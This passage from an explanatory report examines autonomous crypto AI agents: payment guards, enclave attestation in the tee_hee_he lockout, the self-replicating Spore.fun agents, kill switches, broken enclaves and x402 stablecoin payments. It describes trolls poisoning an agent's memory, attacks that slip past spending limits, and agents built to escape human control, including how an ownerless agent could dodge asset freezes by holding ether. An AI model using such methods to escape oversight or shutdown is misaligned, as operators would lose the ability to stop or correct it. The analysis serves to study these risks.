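| Claude Sonnet 3.7, standard | 74 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, ask first | 61 | 36% |

Asking for approval first roughly halved the number of successful attacks, but GPT-4o also finished far fewer of its normal tasks. Part of that drop may have occurred because nobody was there to answer the model's requests during the test. An agent without an owner would have this problem too, since nobody would receive its requests.

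A wallet can enforce rules that the model cannot skip. Ghosh simulated 140 harmful transactions and found that a fixed list of approved contracts and recipients prevented 71.4% of them. Ghosh's system checks each transaction against the owner's policy, then makes the wallet cancel it if the result is worse than the check allowed. It prevented 93.6% of the harmful transactions and let through 97.5% of 120 legitimate ones. The attacks that got past it used many small trades, each within the rules, and a budget of $5,000 per session kept the loss below that amount. Ghosh designed both the system and the attacks, so real thieves might succeed more often.

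This protection works only if the guard alone holds the private key, because an agent with its own copy could sign payments without going through the guard. Ghosh also assumes that an owner sets the policy and knows what it should contain. Whoever can change the policy can set the budget to zero and cut the agent off from its money. Patlan and colleagues object that manual confirmation defeats the purpose of automating the work and should be a last resort.

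That objection is weak for most businesses. An operator who wants an agent to buy data or pay suppliers loses little by approving one payment in a hundred, and doing so protects against rare disasters. The objection is much stronger for someone who wants an agent that no person controls, because every approval requires a person who can refuse.

A developer could avoid part of this trade-off by putting a weekly spending cap in a smart contract that nobody can alter. The cap would limit how much a thief could take each week without giving the agent a supervisor, but nobody could adjust it when circumstances changed. Suppose the market-summary agent, which spends $165 a week, has a permanent cap of $200. If all the prices it pays rose by 25%, its bills would come to about $206, and it could no longer pay them in full even with thousands of dollars in its wallet. A much higher cap would leave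 room for such changes, but it would also let a thief take more.

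## Agents locked in secure hardware and the Spore.fun experiment

Outsiders had to trust Andy Ayrey's account of how he chose Truth Terminal's posts and ai16z's account of who did its trading. In late 2024, some developers tried to replace that trust with evidence anyone could check. They ran agents inside secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. One group used an enclave to lock itself out of an agent's X account for a week. Another launched Spore.fun, a family of agents that issued tokens, were supposed to pay for their own enclaves, and created more agents when their tokens rose far enough in value.

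### How attestation works

Outsiders cannot check whether an operator is keeping a promise not to interfere with her agent. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, a post by the AI company Nous Research and its partners, calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside.

An enclave addresses the problem in five steps:

1. The developer publishes the agent's source code. Anyone can build the program from it and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that comes out completely different if even one character changes.
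2. The hosting machine loads the program into the enclave, and the processor computes the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The program picks a random private key inside the enclave and never sends it out.
4. The program asks the processor for a signed statement, called a quote. This contains the hash, the state of the machine's hardware and firmware, and some data that the program supplies, such as its wallet address. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
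5. An outsider checks the signature, compares the hash with their own, and reads the source code.

Engineers call this remote attestation. It can help establish who holds an agent's private key, which a blockchain's ledger doesn't show. But someone competent has to read the code, because a quote shows only which program is running. If the program contained a line that emailed the key to its developer, the processor would still issue a valid quote. Most people who follow an agent on social media can't read the code themselves, so they have to trust someone who has read it.

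### The pet rock account

Around the end of October 2024, developers from Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, released an agent named tee_hee_he. They called it a pet rock. It posted on X every half hour and could send and receive ether.

The wallet was easy to secure because the program could generate a new private key inside the enclave. The X account was harder because the developers already knew its password and could have regained access by email or phone if it changed. They gave the program the login details for the X account and for an email account that allowed no recovery. Using a web browser, the program changed the email password and then the X password to ones it had generated. It then linked the X account to the locked email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other session.

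Immediately after the password change, the program requested a quote containing the name of the X account. The published code could produce such a quote only after the takeover, so the quote was evidence that the developers no longer had the password.

The lockout was designed to last seven days, after which the program printed the passwords to a log that the developers could read. Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), a catalogue copy of the project's code page, lists a technically irreversible handover as a requirement for true autonomy, but also lists the seven-day recovery period as a security feature. The developers also acknowledged that they could unplug the only machine running the agent.

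Another gap was that the language model ran outside the enclave. The agent's program sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, and the developers trusted it to return the models' real answers. Anyone who controlled that service could have written every post without affecting the quote.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, credit the experiment with demonstrating "economic self-sustainability". The developers' own post doesn't support this, since it mentions no income and states that the agent had no connection with any token. The developers did demonstrate something narrower that was still new compared with Truth Terminal. For a week, a careful stranger who trusted the chip and OpenRouter could rule out that the developers were typing the posts.

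### What a valid quote leaves open

Nous Research calls an agent without attestation of its exclusive ownership "just a sophisticated puppet", but a developer can also control an agent with attestation through instructions written before launch. For example, she could write "praise this coin in every third post" into the character description, lock the program in an enclave, and never need to interfere again. An attentive reader may find the instruction if the description is part of the published code, but the hash may not cover a description that the program loads from somewhere else.

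A quote also doesn't show who can change the program later. Any repair changes the program's hash, so somebody or something has to decide whether the new version may use the old version's keys. If nobody can approve a new version, the agent keeps its faults. Anyone checking an agent's independence should therefore read its update rules as carefully as its code.

Attestation also doesn't show who pays for the enclave. A company could pay for years while the agent's wallet stayed untouched, and the attestation quotes would look the same as if the agent had paid. The enclave runs on a computer that someone owns, and even if the owner can't read the agent's key, they can still switch the computer off when the money runs out.

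Nous Research mentions a simpler method for posts. An agent could sign each message with a private key that exists only in its enclave, and readers could ignore anything without a valid signature. Even if the developer still had the account's password, she could not forge a signed post, but she could delete one without readers knowing what was missing.

### The rules of Spore.fun

Marvin Tong, the founder of Phala, announced Spore.fun on 24 December 2024. Phala is a network that rents out computing in enclaves for cryptocurrency. In the launch essay, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (Tong, 2024), he proposed to let agents compete for money, copy the successful ones with random changes, and shut down the rest. He hoped for millions of agents and ultimately for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). He believed people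 could not design such AI and would have to cultivate it.

Hu and Rong were interested in the more modest question of whether the project could keep producing new forms, as living things do. Researchers in artificial life have long tried to build systems that can. Earlier simulations such as Tierra and Avida, in which small programs copied themselves and competed inside a computer, produced new forms at first but then stalled. Some researchers suspect that a closed simulation runs out of challenges. Spore.fun's agents were exposed to real traders and social media users, who might keep supplying new ones.

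Each agent used the ElizaOS framework inside a Phala enclave. It created a token on Pump.fun, opened an account on X and posted to attract buyers. It was supposed to pay for its computing by selling tokens it had kept. If the token's market capitalisation reached $500,000, the agent could create child agents. If the token did not reach that value within a set period, for example 14 days, the rules required the agent to shut down and transfer its remaining money to a common fund.

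0xjs, a writer for the crypto press, describes how the tokens were divided. The original agent bought 10.1% of its own token's supply at launch, kept 10% and gave 0.1% to ai16z. A child's launch set aside 15.1%, with 10% for the child, 5% for its parent and 0.1% for ai16z. Under Pump.fun's pricing rule, buying 15.1% of a new token costs about 4.9 SOL before fees. A successful parent sold 10 SOL worth of its tokens to start the next generation, almost exactly enough for two children.

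The design gave the agents no customers, so all their money came from people who bought tokens, mostly in the hope of selling them for more. Phala also stood to gain from the agents' survival because it rented them their enclaves. Hu and Rong write that self-funding "behaved as designed", but they give no figures for what the agents sold or paid in rent. Their study doesn't show that any agent covered its costs, or that Phala charged a normal price.

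Tong warned readers not to invest lightly and said the game was "not designed to make you rich". Buyers were still enthusiastic. Six days after the start, 0xjs put the original token's market capitalisation at $40 million and the agent's own holdings at $4.3 million. The agent's 10% share of the token made up $4 million of its holdings, and the rest was probably its stakes in its first two children.

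### Thirteen descendants and one survivor

Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, made up of 946 standalone posts and 16,268 replies to other accounts. They also traced token launches, prices and payments on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two of the project's core developers for an hour each. The blockchain records are the strongest part of this evidence. The developers were well placed to explain what went wrong, but they had a reason to present the project as a success.

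The agents produced 13 descendants in four further generations. The last column shows how quickly the growth ended.

| Generation | New agents | New agents per member of the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

A family of agents can last only if its members average at least one successor each, and in Spore.fun the average fell below one after the third generation. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes the rule as two children per successful parent. But two agents had six children between them, so either a parent could qualify more than once or the developers changed the rule.

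On 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its token had a market capitalisation of $1.1 million, and its wallet showed a balance of $114,072. At face value, that would cover 13 years of running costs at one dollar an hour. If the agent still held the 10% of its token that it was supposed to keep, however, those tokens made up about $110,000 of the balance, and selling them would probably have brought in much less.

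The token has since lost nearly all its remaining value. According to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*, it peaked on 1 January 2025 at about 8 cents, or $81 million for the whole supply. On 27 November 2026 the whole supply was quoted at $61,630, and traders had exchanged less than seven cents' worth in the previous 24 hours. At that price, ten per cent of the supply would be worth about $6,200, which would last less than nine months if spent at one dollar an hour.

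It is unclear what happened to the original agent after May 2025, and a price listing can't show whether its server is still running. If it is, current income from the agent's token can hardly be paying for it. The money would have to come from earlier sales, or from Phala or another sponsor.

### Automated buyers and the programmers' repairs

Every payment on Solana is public, so anyone could watch the wallets that paid for new agents. Traders known as snipers, many of them automated, watched these wallets. When a parent launched a child's token, they bought large amounts in the same block, the batch of transactions that the network records together. Ordinary buyers arrived seconds later and found a much higher price.

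Suppose a sniper spends 20 SOL immediately after the launch has set aside its 15.1%. Pump.fun's pricing rule gives the sniper about 34% of the supply and raises the price to nearly two and a half times its previous level. The next buyers pay the higher price, and the sniper can sell to them at any time. If the sniper sells everything, the price collapses, and the new agent may never reach the $500,000 it needs to survive.

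The developers responded with two fixes. The first split the launch money among seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least. This annoyed legitimate buyers, who called it a "pre-announced rug" (from "rug pull", a launch whose creators abandon the buyers), presumably because anyone who had bought one of the other six was left with a worthless token. In the second, the agent created candidates in several rounds, abandoned any that attracted suspicious early buying, and announced a token's address only when the pattern of purchases looked natural.

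Hu and Rong describe these exchanges as a rapid evolutionary arms race. They write that snipers wiped out Generation 1, although the original agent, the only one before Adam and Eve, was the survivor in May. The generation numbers in this part of their account may refer to successive launch methods. Programmers wrote the defences. No agent developed one through mutation or inherited one because its parent had survived by using it. Hu and Rong acknowledge elsewhere that the developers' interventions were crucial for later generations, and ask whether agents that need such protection are really evolving in the wild.

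The repairs also show that the developers could still decide what code new agents would run. People wrote the software and rewrote it when it failed, and holders of the parent's token voted on the children's characteristics and purpose. Phala nevertheless advertised that the agents evolved "without human intervention", and the project's first rule was that only AI may create AI. The enclaves protected a running agent from interference but did not prevent people from designing new ones.

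### How trolls filled an agent's memory

The agent also stored every mention and reply it received on X and used them in later posts. Trolls noticed that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent began to repeat it too. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues about a more serious case, in which people flooded the agent's feed with messages about "Betty's token" until it treated the token as its own.

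An enclave doesn't protect against this. Strangers shaped what the agent wrote even though the program was unaltered, the key was secret and any attestation quote would have been valid. In Patlan and colleagues' experiments, the same weakness cost agents money. An enclave also makes the damage harder to repair, since the people who would normally delete the false record may not be able to access it. An outsider can correct the error only by sending the agent more messages.

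### Whether Adam and Eve made up their own minds

The original agent's two children, Adam and Eve, had identical code. About two weeks after their launch, a developer proposed letting the community contribute "DNA", meaning behavioural settings, to their offspring. Adam posted that its descendants should have "no human-interaction features", while Eve supported the idea. Tong then wrote a memo that turned the disagreement into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would launch without protection against snipers, and many were expected to fail. Eve's would accept proposals from people, cap individual contributions and reserve fixed shares for trading, running costs and the parent.

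Hu and Rong call this "emergent self-determination" and "a form of cultural speciation". In the same passage, they say the posts came from a language model working with different stored memories, and the difference did not reflect conscious decisions or intent. The second description is better supported, though it may still overstate the role of memory.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. Suppose a model would reject the developer's proposal 30% of the time. Two copies with identical memories would then disagree in 42% of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). One disagreement between two agents is therefore weak evidence that two weeks on social media had changed them.

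A better test would present the proposal to many fresh copies, half with Adam's stored memory and half with Eve's, and compare how often each group rejected it. A large difference would show that the memories affected the decision, but it would not show self-determination, because people had written many of the messages in those memories. If trolls could teach an agent an insult by repetition, persistent fans could perhaps have taught another to distrust human involvement.

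Hu and Rong also call Adam's post unprompted, although they present it as a response to the developer's proposal. Perhaps nobody asked Adam directly, but it stored what people said to it, so the proposal may well have been in its prompt.

The posts had consequences only because Tong treated them as decisions. If Adam had posted the opposite the next day, a person would have had to choose which one to follow. The rules also came from Tong, since "no human-interaction features" does not imply that a launch should go without protection against snipers.

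By May 2025, Adam, Eve and all their descendants had stopped, so neither set of rules kept a family of agents going.

### Copying by rule

Hu and Rong call the reproduction of Spore.fun's agents "entirely algorithmic". When the market capitalisation of an agent's token passed $500,000, a routine created a wallet for the child agent, launched the child's token and copied the parent's settings. The rule didn't require the language model to want a child or understand what one was, so an agent whose posts opposed reproduction would presumably have reproduced too if enough people had bought its token.

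This doesn't by itself rule out evolution. Bacteria don't choose to divide either, and natural selection works on them because offspring inherit differences that affect survival. Spore.fun's agents were copied, but there is little evidence that the copies inherited differences of this kind. The rules required random mutations, for instance in how often an agent posted, yet Hu and Rong describe the first two children as identical. Buyers also put a lot of money into both tokens almost immediately after launch, before they could have learned much about how either agent behaved. Tong assumed that an agent that made money had strong "DNA", but a token's price could rise simply because the project was getting attention at the time.

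Timing probably mattered more than any inherited trait. The original token peaked on 1 January 2025, just as AI agent tokens as a group were reaching their highest prices. An agent launched in the first days could reach $500,000 on excitement alone, while one launched a few months later had to find buyers in a falling market. Hu and Rong accept that five generations did not demonstrate open-ended evolution.

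Spore.fun's copies didn't make any agent harder to stop. At the third level of Qu and colleagues' scheme, an agent continues through its copies when one of them stops. A child of Spore.fun, however, had its own token, wallet and memories, had to find its own buyers, and depended on the same company's enclaves as its parent. Copying would look more like a choice if an agent had decided when to do it, looked for a different host, or declined to copy itself because its children kept failing.

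### The kill switch

The developers built in a switch to stop the agents. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that if an agent's market capitalisation falls for two weeks, its "health score" triggers the switch and the server stops running it. Hu and Rong write more broadly that the developers could use the switch to end any agent at will. The difference matters because being able to use the switch at any time makes the developers the agents' operators in the ordinary sense, whereas a fixed rule that everyone can read in advance leaves them no discretion.

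The original agent's survival suggests that the developers did not apply the rule mechanically, at least in the simple form the interviewee described. Its token lost almost 99% of its value between 1 January and 18 May 2025, but the agent was still running. The health score may have included other measures, or the developers may have added the switch later or exempted their best-known agent. In each case, a person would have made a decision about which agents survived.

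The switch was a sensible precaution for an experiment that took money from the public. If an agent had started promoting a fraud, the developers could have shut the agent down within minutes. But the switch is hard to reconcile with the project's claim that the agents' survival depended only on their success.

### Why people build agents that they cannot control

Hu and colleagues also asked their thirteen interviewees why they built such agents, and analysed ten recorded talks and panel discussions. The most common motive was distrust of people. Cryptocurrency investors have often lost money to founders who sold their tokens or emptied a shared fund. One developer said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another asked how anyone could deposit money with an agent unless its builder had proved that nobody could hijack it.

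Other interviewees wanted continuity. The creator of a social app said that an agent can keep carrying out its policy after people leave an organisation, without anyone waking up at 3 a.m. to approve a payment. He also valued the public record of votes and payments, which lets members check that an agent did what a proposal required. A researcher made a similar point about agents that manage their own budgets in public.

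These motives are strongest for simple, well-defined jobs. If a group has agreed to pay a fixed grant to every project that passes a vote, taking control of the payments away from the treasurer prevents theft. But an ordinary smart contract can do that without a language model. A model is useful when the job requires judgement, such as deciding whether a project has done what it promised. The group then has to trust the model's judgement and whoever wrote its prompt, because the enclave keeps the treasurer from stealing but doesn't improve the model's decisions.

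The interviewees knew about this problem. One developer compared leaving such an agent without safeguards to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". The creator of the social app reported that agents there had published content that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete it. Several interviewees worried about responsibility. One developer thought his team was legally responsible for whatever an agent did because the team kept it running, even though someone else had launched its coin.

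Another interviewee pointed out that it is hard to prove an agent has stopped for good. Attestation can show that a program is running, but there is no equivalent evidence that nobody is running another copy elsewhere. A court that ordered a developer to shut down an agent might have to rely on the developer's word, even though enclaves were supposed to remove the need for that kind of trust.

Hu and colleagues argue that if developers include a kill switch, users have to trust whoever controls it, but if they leave it out, nobody can stop an agent that goes wrong. One interviewee suggested a compromise in which a named group of people could jointly freeze an agent or approve its updates. Users would still have to trust the group, but they would know who its members were, and power would be divided among them. For an agent that handles other people's money, that seems better than either extreme.

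The interviews are better evidence of what builders hope for than of what their agents do. The researchers found many participants through other participants' contacts, and most were developers or founders with a stake in the technology. The paper also accepts some claims too readily. It describes ai16z as a fund fully managed by an agent, although people did the trading. It says that no higher power can shut such agents down, but several interviewees said that most current agents would collapse if someone cut off their data or access to outside services.

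### Broken enclaves

All these arrangements depend on the processor keeping its data secret. In 2025, security researchers broke the protections of enclaves in commercial use. By 28 October, members of Flashbots Collective, a forum connected with one of the organisations that built tee_hee_he, were discussing an attack called TEE.fail.

An attacker who can read an enclave's memory could copy the agent's private key, spend its money and sign messages in its name. Nothing on the ledger would look unusual. A leak of the processor's own signing key would be worse, because an attacker could sign a quote for a program that had never run in an enclave. A person could then write an agent's posts and use a valid quote as false evidence that no person was involved.

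The enclave is meant to keep out the people who have the machine, but they are also the best placed to attack its hardware. The developers of tee_hee_he controlled the single computer it ran on. On an open network such as Phala's, strangers can supply the computers, so an agent's key may be inside hardware owned by someone its users know nothing about. A reputable data centre with locked rooms and a business to lose is probably safer, but relying on its reputation brings back some of the trust that attestation was supposed to replace.

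Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and a careful user can reject quotes from machines that lack the update. But these measures can't restore confidence in old quotes. If researchers find a flaw in 2025 that had existed for years, a quote from 2024 may no longer rule out interference by someone who already knew about it.

Attestation is still useful after these attacks, but it is better treated as an obstacle to cheating than as proof of an agent's independence. Few people would break into a processor to post jokes from an agent's account, but a wallet holding a few million dollars is a much more attractive target. The evidence of independence is therefore weakest for the agents with the most money. No such attack on tee_hee_he or Spore.fun is publicly known. The snipers and trolls who harmed Spore.fun's agents did not need to break into the hardware, because they could act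 through the public blockchain and X.

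## How software pays without a bank account

An enclave can keep an agent's private key secret, but the agent still needs sellers who will accept its money. Most companies that sell data or computing online expect customers to have a card and an account. x402, an open standard introduced by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2025, lets a program pay for a single request in stablecoins instead. Software has since made well over 100 million payments this way. Most were worth less than ten cents, and AI agents probably account for only a small share of the money.

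### One request, one payment

The name comes from HTTP, the rules by which browsers and servers exchange messages. A server answers each request with a numeric code, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402 means "Payment Required", but for decades hardly anyone used it. Coinbase's *x402*, the code page for the standard, describes a typical payment:

1. A program asks a server for something, such as the current price of a token.
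2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of the payments it accepts, giving the amount, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The program chooses an option and signs a payment with its private key, but doesn't broadcast it.
4. The program repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
5. The server checks the payment itself or asks an intermediary, called a facilitator, to do so.
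6. If the payment is valid, the server prepares the answer, and the server or the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain.
7. After the blockchain confirms the payment, the server delivers the answer with a receipt.

The facilitator never has the program's key. The *x402 Reference* by PayAI, a company that runs a facilitator, lists what the program signs: the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount, a start and end time, and a random number that works only once. The payment in its example is valid for 65 seconds. If the facilitator changed the amount or the recipient, the signature would no longer match, and the random number stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice. The facilitator also checks the payer's balance and simulates the transfer before it approves the payment.

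CoinGecko, a company that sells cryptocurrency market data, charges half a cent in USDC for each request, according to its *Pay-Per-Use Crypto Data (x402)*. The buyer needs no account and no API key, the password a program normally uses to identify its customer account. To look up the price of ether, an agent signs a payment and receives the price in return. Checking every five minutes takes 288 requests a day and costs $1.44.

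A seller who uses Coinbase's facilitator pays $0.001 for each blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 in a month, according to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*. That fee takes a fifth of the half-cent price, leaving the seller $0.004. A seller with many small sales can reduce the fee per sale by collecting thousands of payments in one transaction. The agent pays only the half cent. According to Coinbase's *Facilitator*, the facilitator covers the network fee, so the agent doesn't need ether for it.

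### Where somebody can still refuse

Software can create a wallet, sign payments and receive them without providing a name or document. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* states that buyers and sellers can trade without accounts, subscriptions or API keys. But the seller can ask for a login, and the facilitator can decline the payment. Coinbase's facilitator refuses payments involving addresses that are under US sanctions or that its screening marks as high-risk. It also requires the seller, but not the buyer, to have a Coinbase API key.

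The news site CryptoSlate points out that the standard is neutral, but political pressure concentrates on the companies that run facilitators. The standard makes facilitators optional, so sellers can avoid this pressure by checking and submitting payments directly, but most apparently don't. In August 2026, twenty wallets relayed nine in ten x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase runs, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). One wallet had funded all twenty in identical instalments, so they probably have a single operator, whom Bitquery could not identify.

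Large exchanges check a buyer's identity before selling USDC, but an operator, a donor or a customer can send it to an agent's address without a check. An agent that sells something through x402 gets paid the same way.

The buyer has little protection if the seller doesn't deliver what was promised. Stablecoin Insider's *How to price an x402 API in USDC* notes that a completed USDC payment has no equivalent of a card chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back from the merchant. This hardly matters for half a cent of data, but an agent that spends its last $200 on a month of computing has no money left to rent another server if the first never appears.

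### Wallets that companies sell for agents

Coinbase released Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that users can limit the size of each transaction and the total an agent spends in a session. Coinbase for Agents followed in June. Riley's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) describes how a customer connects an existing Coinbase account to an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT and sets spending limits. The assistant can then trade, or pay for research and computing through x402.

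Coinbase added more precise limits on 11 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). A customer can cap each trade (for example, at $100), cap the total over 24 hours, and set a loss (for example, 5%) at which the agent stops trading. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports that the limits run on Coinbase's servers and that changing them requires the customer's password and a second login step. A stranger who manipulates the agent therefore can't make it exceed the limits. But only the customer can restart trading after an automatic stop, so if the customer has died, reaching the loss limit ends the agent's trading permanently.

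Base announced wallet access for agents on the same day. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* (2026) reports that agents can receive, transfer and spend money, and mentions no limits. Any program with a private key could already do all three on Base, so the feature probably makes agents easier to set up without letting them do anything new.

Other companies combine stablecoins with ordinary banking. Wirex gives each agent on its Navoka service a bank account number, a debit card and stablecoin wallets, according to The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*. The customer chooses the permitted merchants, countries and daily caps, and can freeze the card with a kill switch. If the customer revokes access, Wirex erases the machine that the agent runs on. The agent's account is separate from the customer's own money, but the customer controls it.

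The Paypers' *Rain launches Agent Vaults for AI agent payments* gives the example of a bakery owner who puts $5,000 into a balance for her agent. She lets the agent pay only suppliers and requires her approval for payments above $1,500. The agent pays two suppliers $640 and $800 without asking her, but a $2,400 equipment purchase has to wait for her approval. The $5,000 consists of stablecoins in a non-custodial wallet, meaning Rain doesn't hold it for her. For each purchase, Rain issues a Visa or Mastercard number that works for a single task, so the suppliers don't need to know that cryptocurrency is involved.

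Nearly all these products are for customers who delegate tasks to an agent. The customer provides the money, sets the limits and can withdraw permission. If the service is linked to a bank or exchange account, a company also knows who the customer is. A developer who wants an agent without such a customer doesn't need to buy a special wallet, because free software can create a private key and sign x402 payments with it. The products on sale are therefore much better evidence of what businesses want from agents than of what an anonymous developer could build.

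### How much software really pays

In October 2026, the blockchain payments analysis company Chainalysis published a widely repeated count in its *Geography of Crypto Report 2026*. According to BTC-ECHO's German article *USDC im Aufwind?*, the report found more than 138 million x402 payments on Base since May 2025, more than 87% of them between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. A Turkish article on the same report, *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, lists data, financial analysis, code checks and answers from AI models among the purchases. It also stresses that the count doesn't show how many users there were or how much they spent.

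Other counts do give dollar values. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports a study of Base that found nearly the same number of payments as Chainalysis. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, also covers Solana and Polygon. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower, adjusted total, presumably after removing some artificial activity.

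| Source | What it counts | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTC-ECHO, from Chainalysis | x402 on Base since May 2025 | More than 138 million | Not given | Not given |
| EconoTimes | Settlements on Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
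| Bitquery | All payments with a similar signature on five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | $142 |

The average payment of 32 cents on Base is misleading because a few large payments make up most of the value. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reports that payments above one dollar made up 95% of x402's value on Base. In a similar distribution, with ninety-nine payments of one cent and one of $30, the average is about 31 cents and the $30 payment makes up 97% of the total.

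Bitquery's $2.59 billion is so much larger because it includes transfers by shops, trading venues and others that use the same signature method as x402, which borrowed it from an older standard. A single contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounts for 88% of the money, so most of the total is people moving their own savings, not spending by AI agents.

Another high figure comes from x402's own website, which recorded 75.41 million payments worth $24.24 million in the 30 days to 24 August 2026, according to Alexandra, a writer for Stablecoin Insider. That would be nearly half the value that Hodge found since May 2025. Bitquery counted a broader class of payments on five blockchains but found only 18.3 million in August. It also found about 870,000 tiny payments in a one-day sample on Solana, which suggests roughly 27 million more for the month. The website's total is therefore hard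 to reconcile with the other counts.

### Why the counts don't show how many agents there are

The ledger doesn't show what initiated a payment or whether a person approved it. A payment from a language model that compared ten sellers leaves the same record as one from a script that runs every hour or from a developer testing her own server. Counts of payments or wallets don't show how many agents there are either, because one agent can make millions of payments and one person can own hundreds of wallets.

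Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This cut the total from $52.7 million to $25.62 million. Some honest new businesses have fewer than ten buyers, so the excluded half isn't all fake, but it isn't good evidence of a market.

He then applied two tests for agents. The looser test accepted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required activity over several months, plus either payments to more than one seller or an entry in a public register of agents. Payers who passed the looser test accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $1.9 million since May 2025, and those who also passed the stricter test accounted for 0.6%, or roughly $154,000.

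Both tests are rough. An agent that makes the same half-cent purchase every hour fails, as Hodge acknowledges, because its payments never vary. Varied payments don't prove that a model is exercising judgement either. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid 183,820 different prices but bought everything from one address, making 13.2 million payments in 52 days, or about three every second. Hodge's first screen would presumably exclude this wallet, but its payments show how ordinary metering can produce thousands of prices without anyone choosing between products.

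On Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent a few dozen others 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent, worth about $57,000. (Bitquery's introduction gives $57,000 as the total for agent payments on both networks, but its list of addresses assigns that sum to Polygon alone.) This loop and the busy wallet on Base accounted for 83% of the payments that Bitquery classed as agent payments. The loops could be load tests, metered services or attempts to make the standard look popular. Bitquery calls the remaining payments, about 2.2 million a month, the honest size of agent commerce. That figure still includes small payments made by any software, whether or not a language model is involved.

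What buyers paid for also changed with fashion. In late 2025, much of the money appeared to go toward creating memecoins, according to Hodge. In the first half of 2026, most of it passed through one payment contract, and AI services took a larger share again only in the middle of the year. A total that starts in May 2025 combines these periods.

Chainalysis sees signs of more serious use. BTC-ECHO reports that the typical time between putting money in a wallet and making the first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. The share of wallets that received more money within 30 days rose from 70.6% for those first funded in the third quarter of 2025 to 89.3% for those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. These figures cover only wallets that made payments on at least two days, so they leave out people who tried x402 once and gave up. More importantly, regular refills usually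 come from a person. The trend therefore supports the idea that people are giving agents budgets, but it is not evidence that agents are earning the money themselves.

Bitquery found 54,383 addresses that received a payment on Base in August, and the median one collected $2.50 that month. That would run an agent for two and a half hours at the very low cost of one dollar an hour. Fewer than 6% of the sellers active in July received anything in August, but among 95 sellers with at least 1,000 payments in July, 96.8% were still trading a month later. A small group has found regular buyers, though the ledger doesn't show whether companies or agents run those sellers.

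Hodge puts spending by agents at $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. Even the higher amount would cover only about 15 agents running around the clock at one dollar an hour, if they received all of it and had no other costs. Agents therefore couldn't currently support many other agents by buying from them. To cover its costs, an agent needs people or companies as customers.

### Who can freeze the money

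USDC made up 99.6% of the money in Hodge's count, so its issuer, Circle, can block nearly every x402 payment. The USDC contract keeps a list of blocked addresses. If Circle adds an agent's address to the list, the balance stays visible and the private key still produces valid signatures, but the contract rejects every transfer. A facilitator that simulates the transfer in advance would reject the payment before the seller delivered anything. Tether can similarly block addresses for its stablecoin, USDT.

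Stablecoin issuers have legal reasons to freeze tokens. US sanctions law requires American companies such as Circle to block the property of people and organisations on the Treasury's sanctions list. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US stablecoin law, also requires issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens. After the Treasury sanctioned the mixing service Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle blocked the listed addresses, many of which belonged to smart contracts. An issuer can therefore freeze money without knowing who, if anyone, controls an address.

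An ownerless agent would have particular trouble getting a freeze lifted. A company can hire a lawyer and show where its money came from. The agent could write a persuasive appeal, but it would have no identity document or legal standing, and anyone who argued its case might have to explain their connection to it.

Bitcoin and ether, unlike USDC, have no issuer that can freeze them. An agent could keep its savings in ether and exchange a few dollars' worth for USDC before each purchase, using an exchange pool that doesn't require identification. A freeze would then affect only the small amount it was about to spend. However, the value of its savings would change with the price of ether. Savings of $2,400 would cover 100 days at one dollar an hour, but only 60 days if ether fell by 40%. If the agent needed dollars in a bank account, it would also have to use an exchange that checks identity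 and can refuse a withdrawal.

TFTC, a site that favours bitcoin, criticises agent payments for relying on USDC and a network that Coinbase controls. The criticism is fair if the goal is money that no company can stop, but most buyers and sellers want the cent paid for a piece of data to hold its value until the next day.

### Whether agents need cryptocurrency

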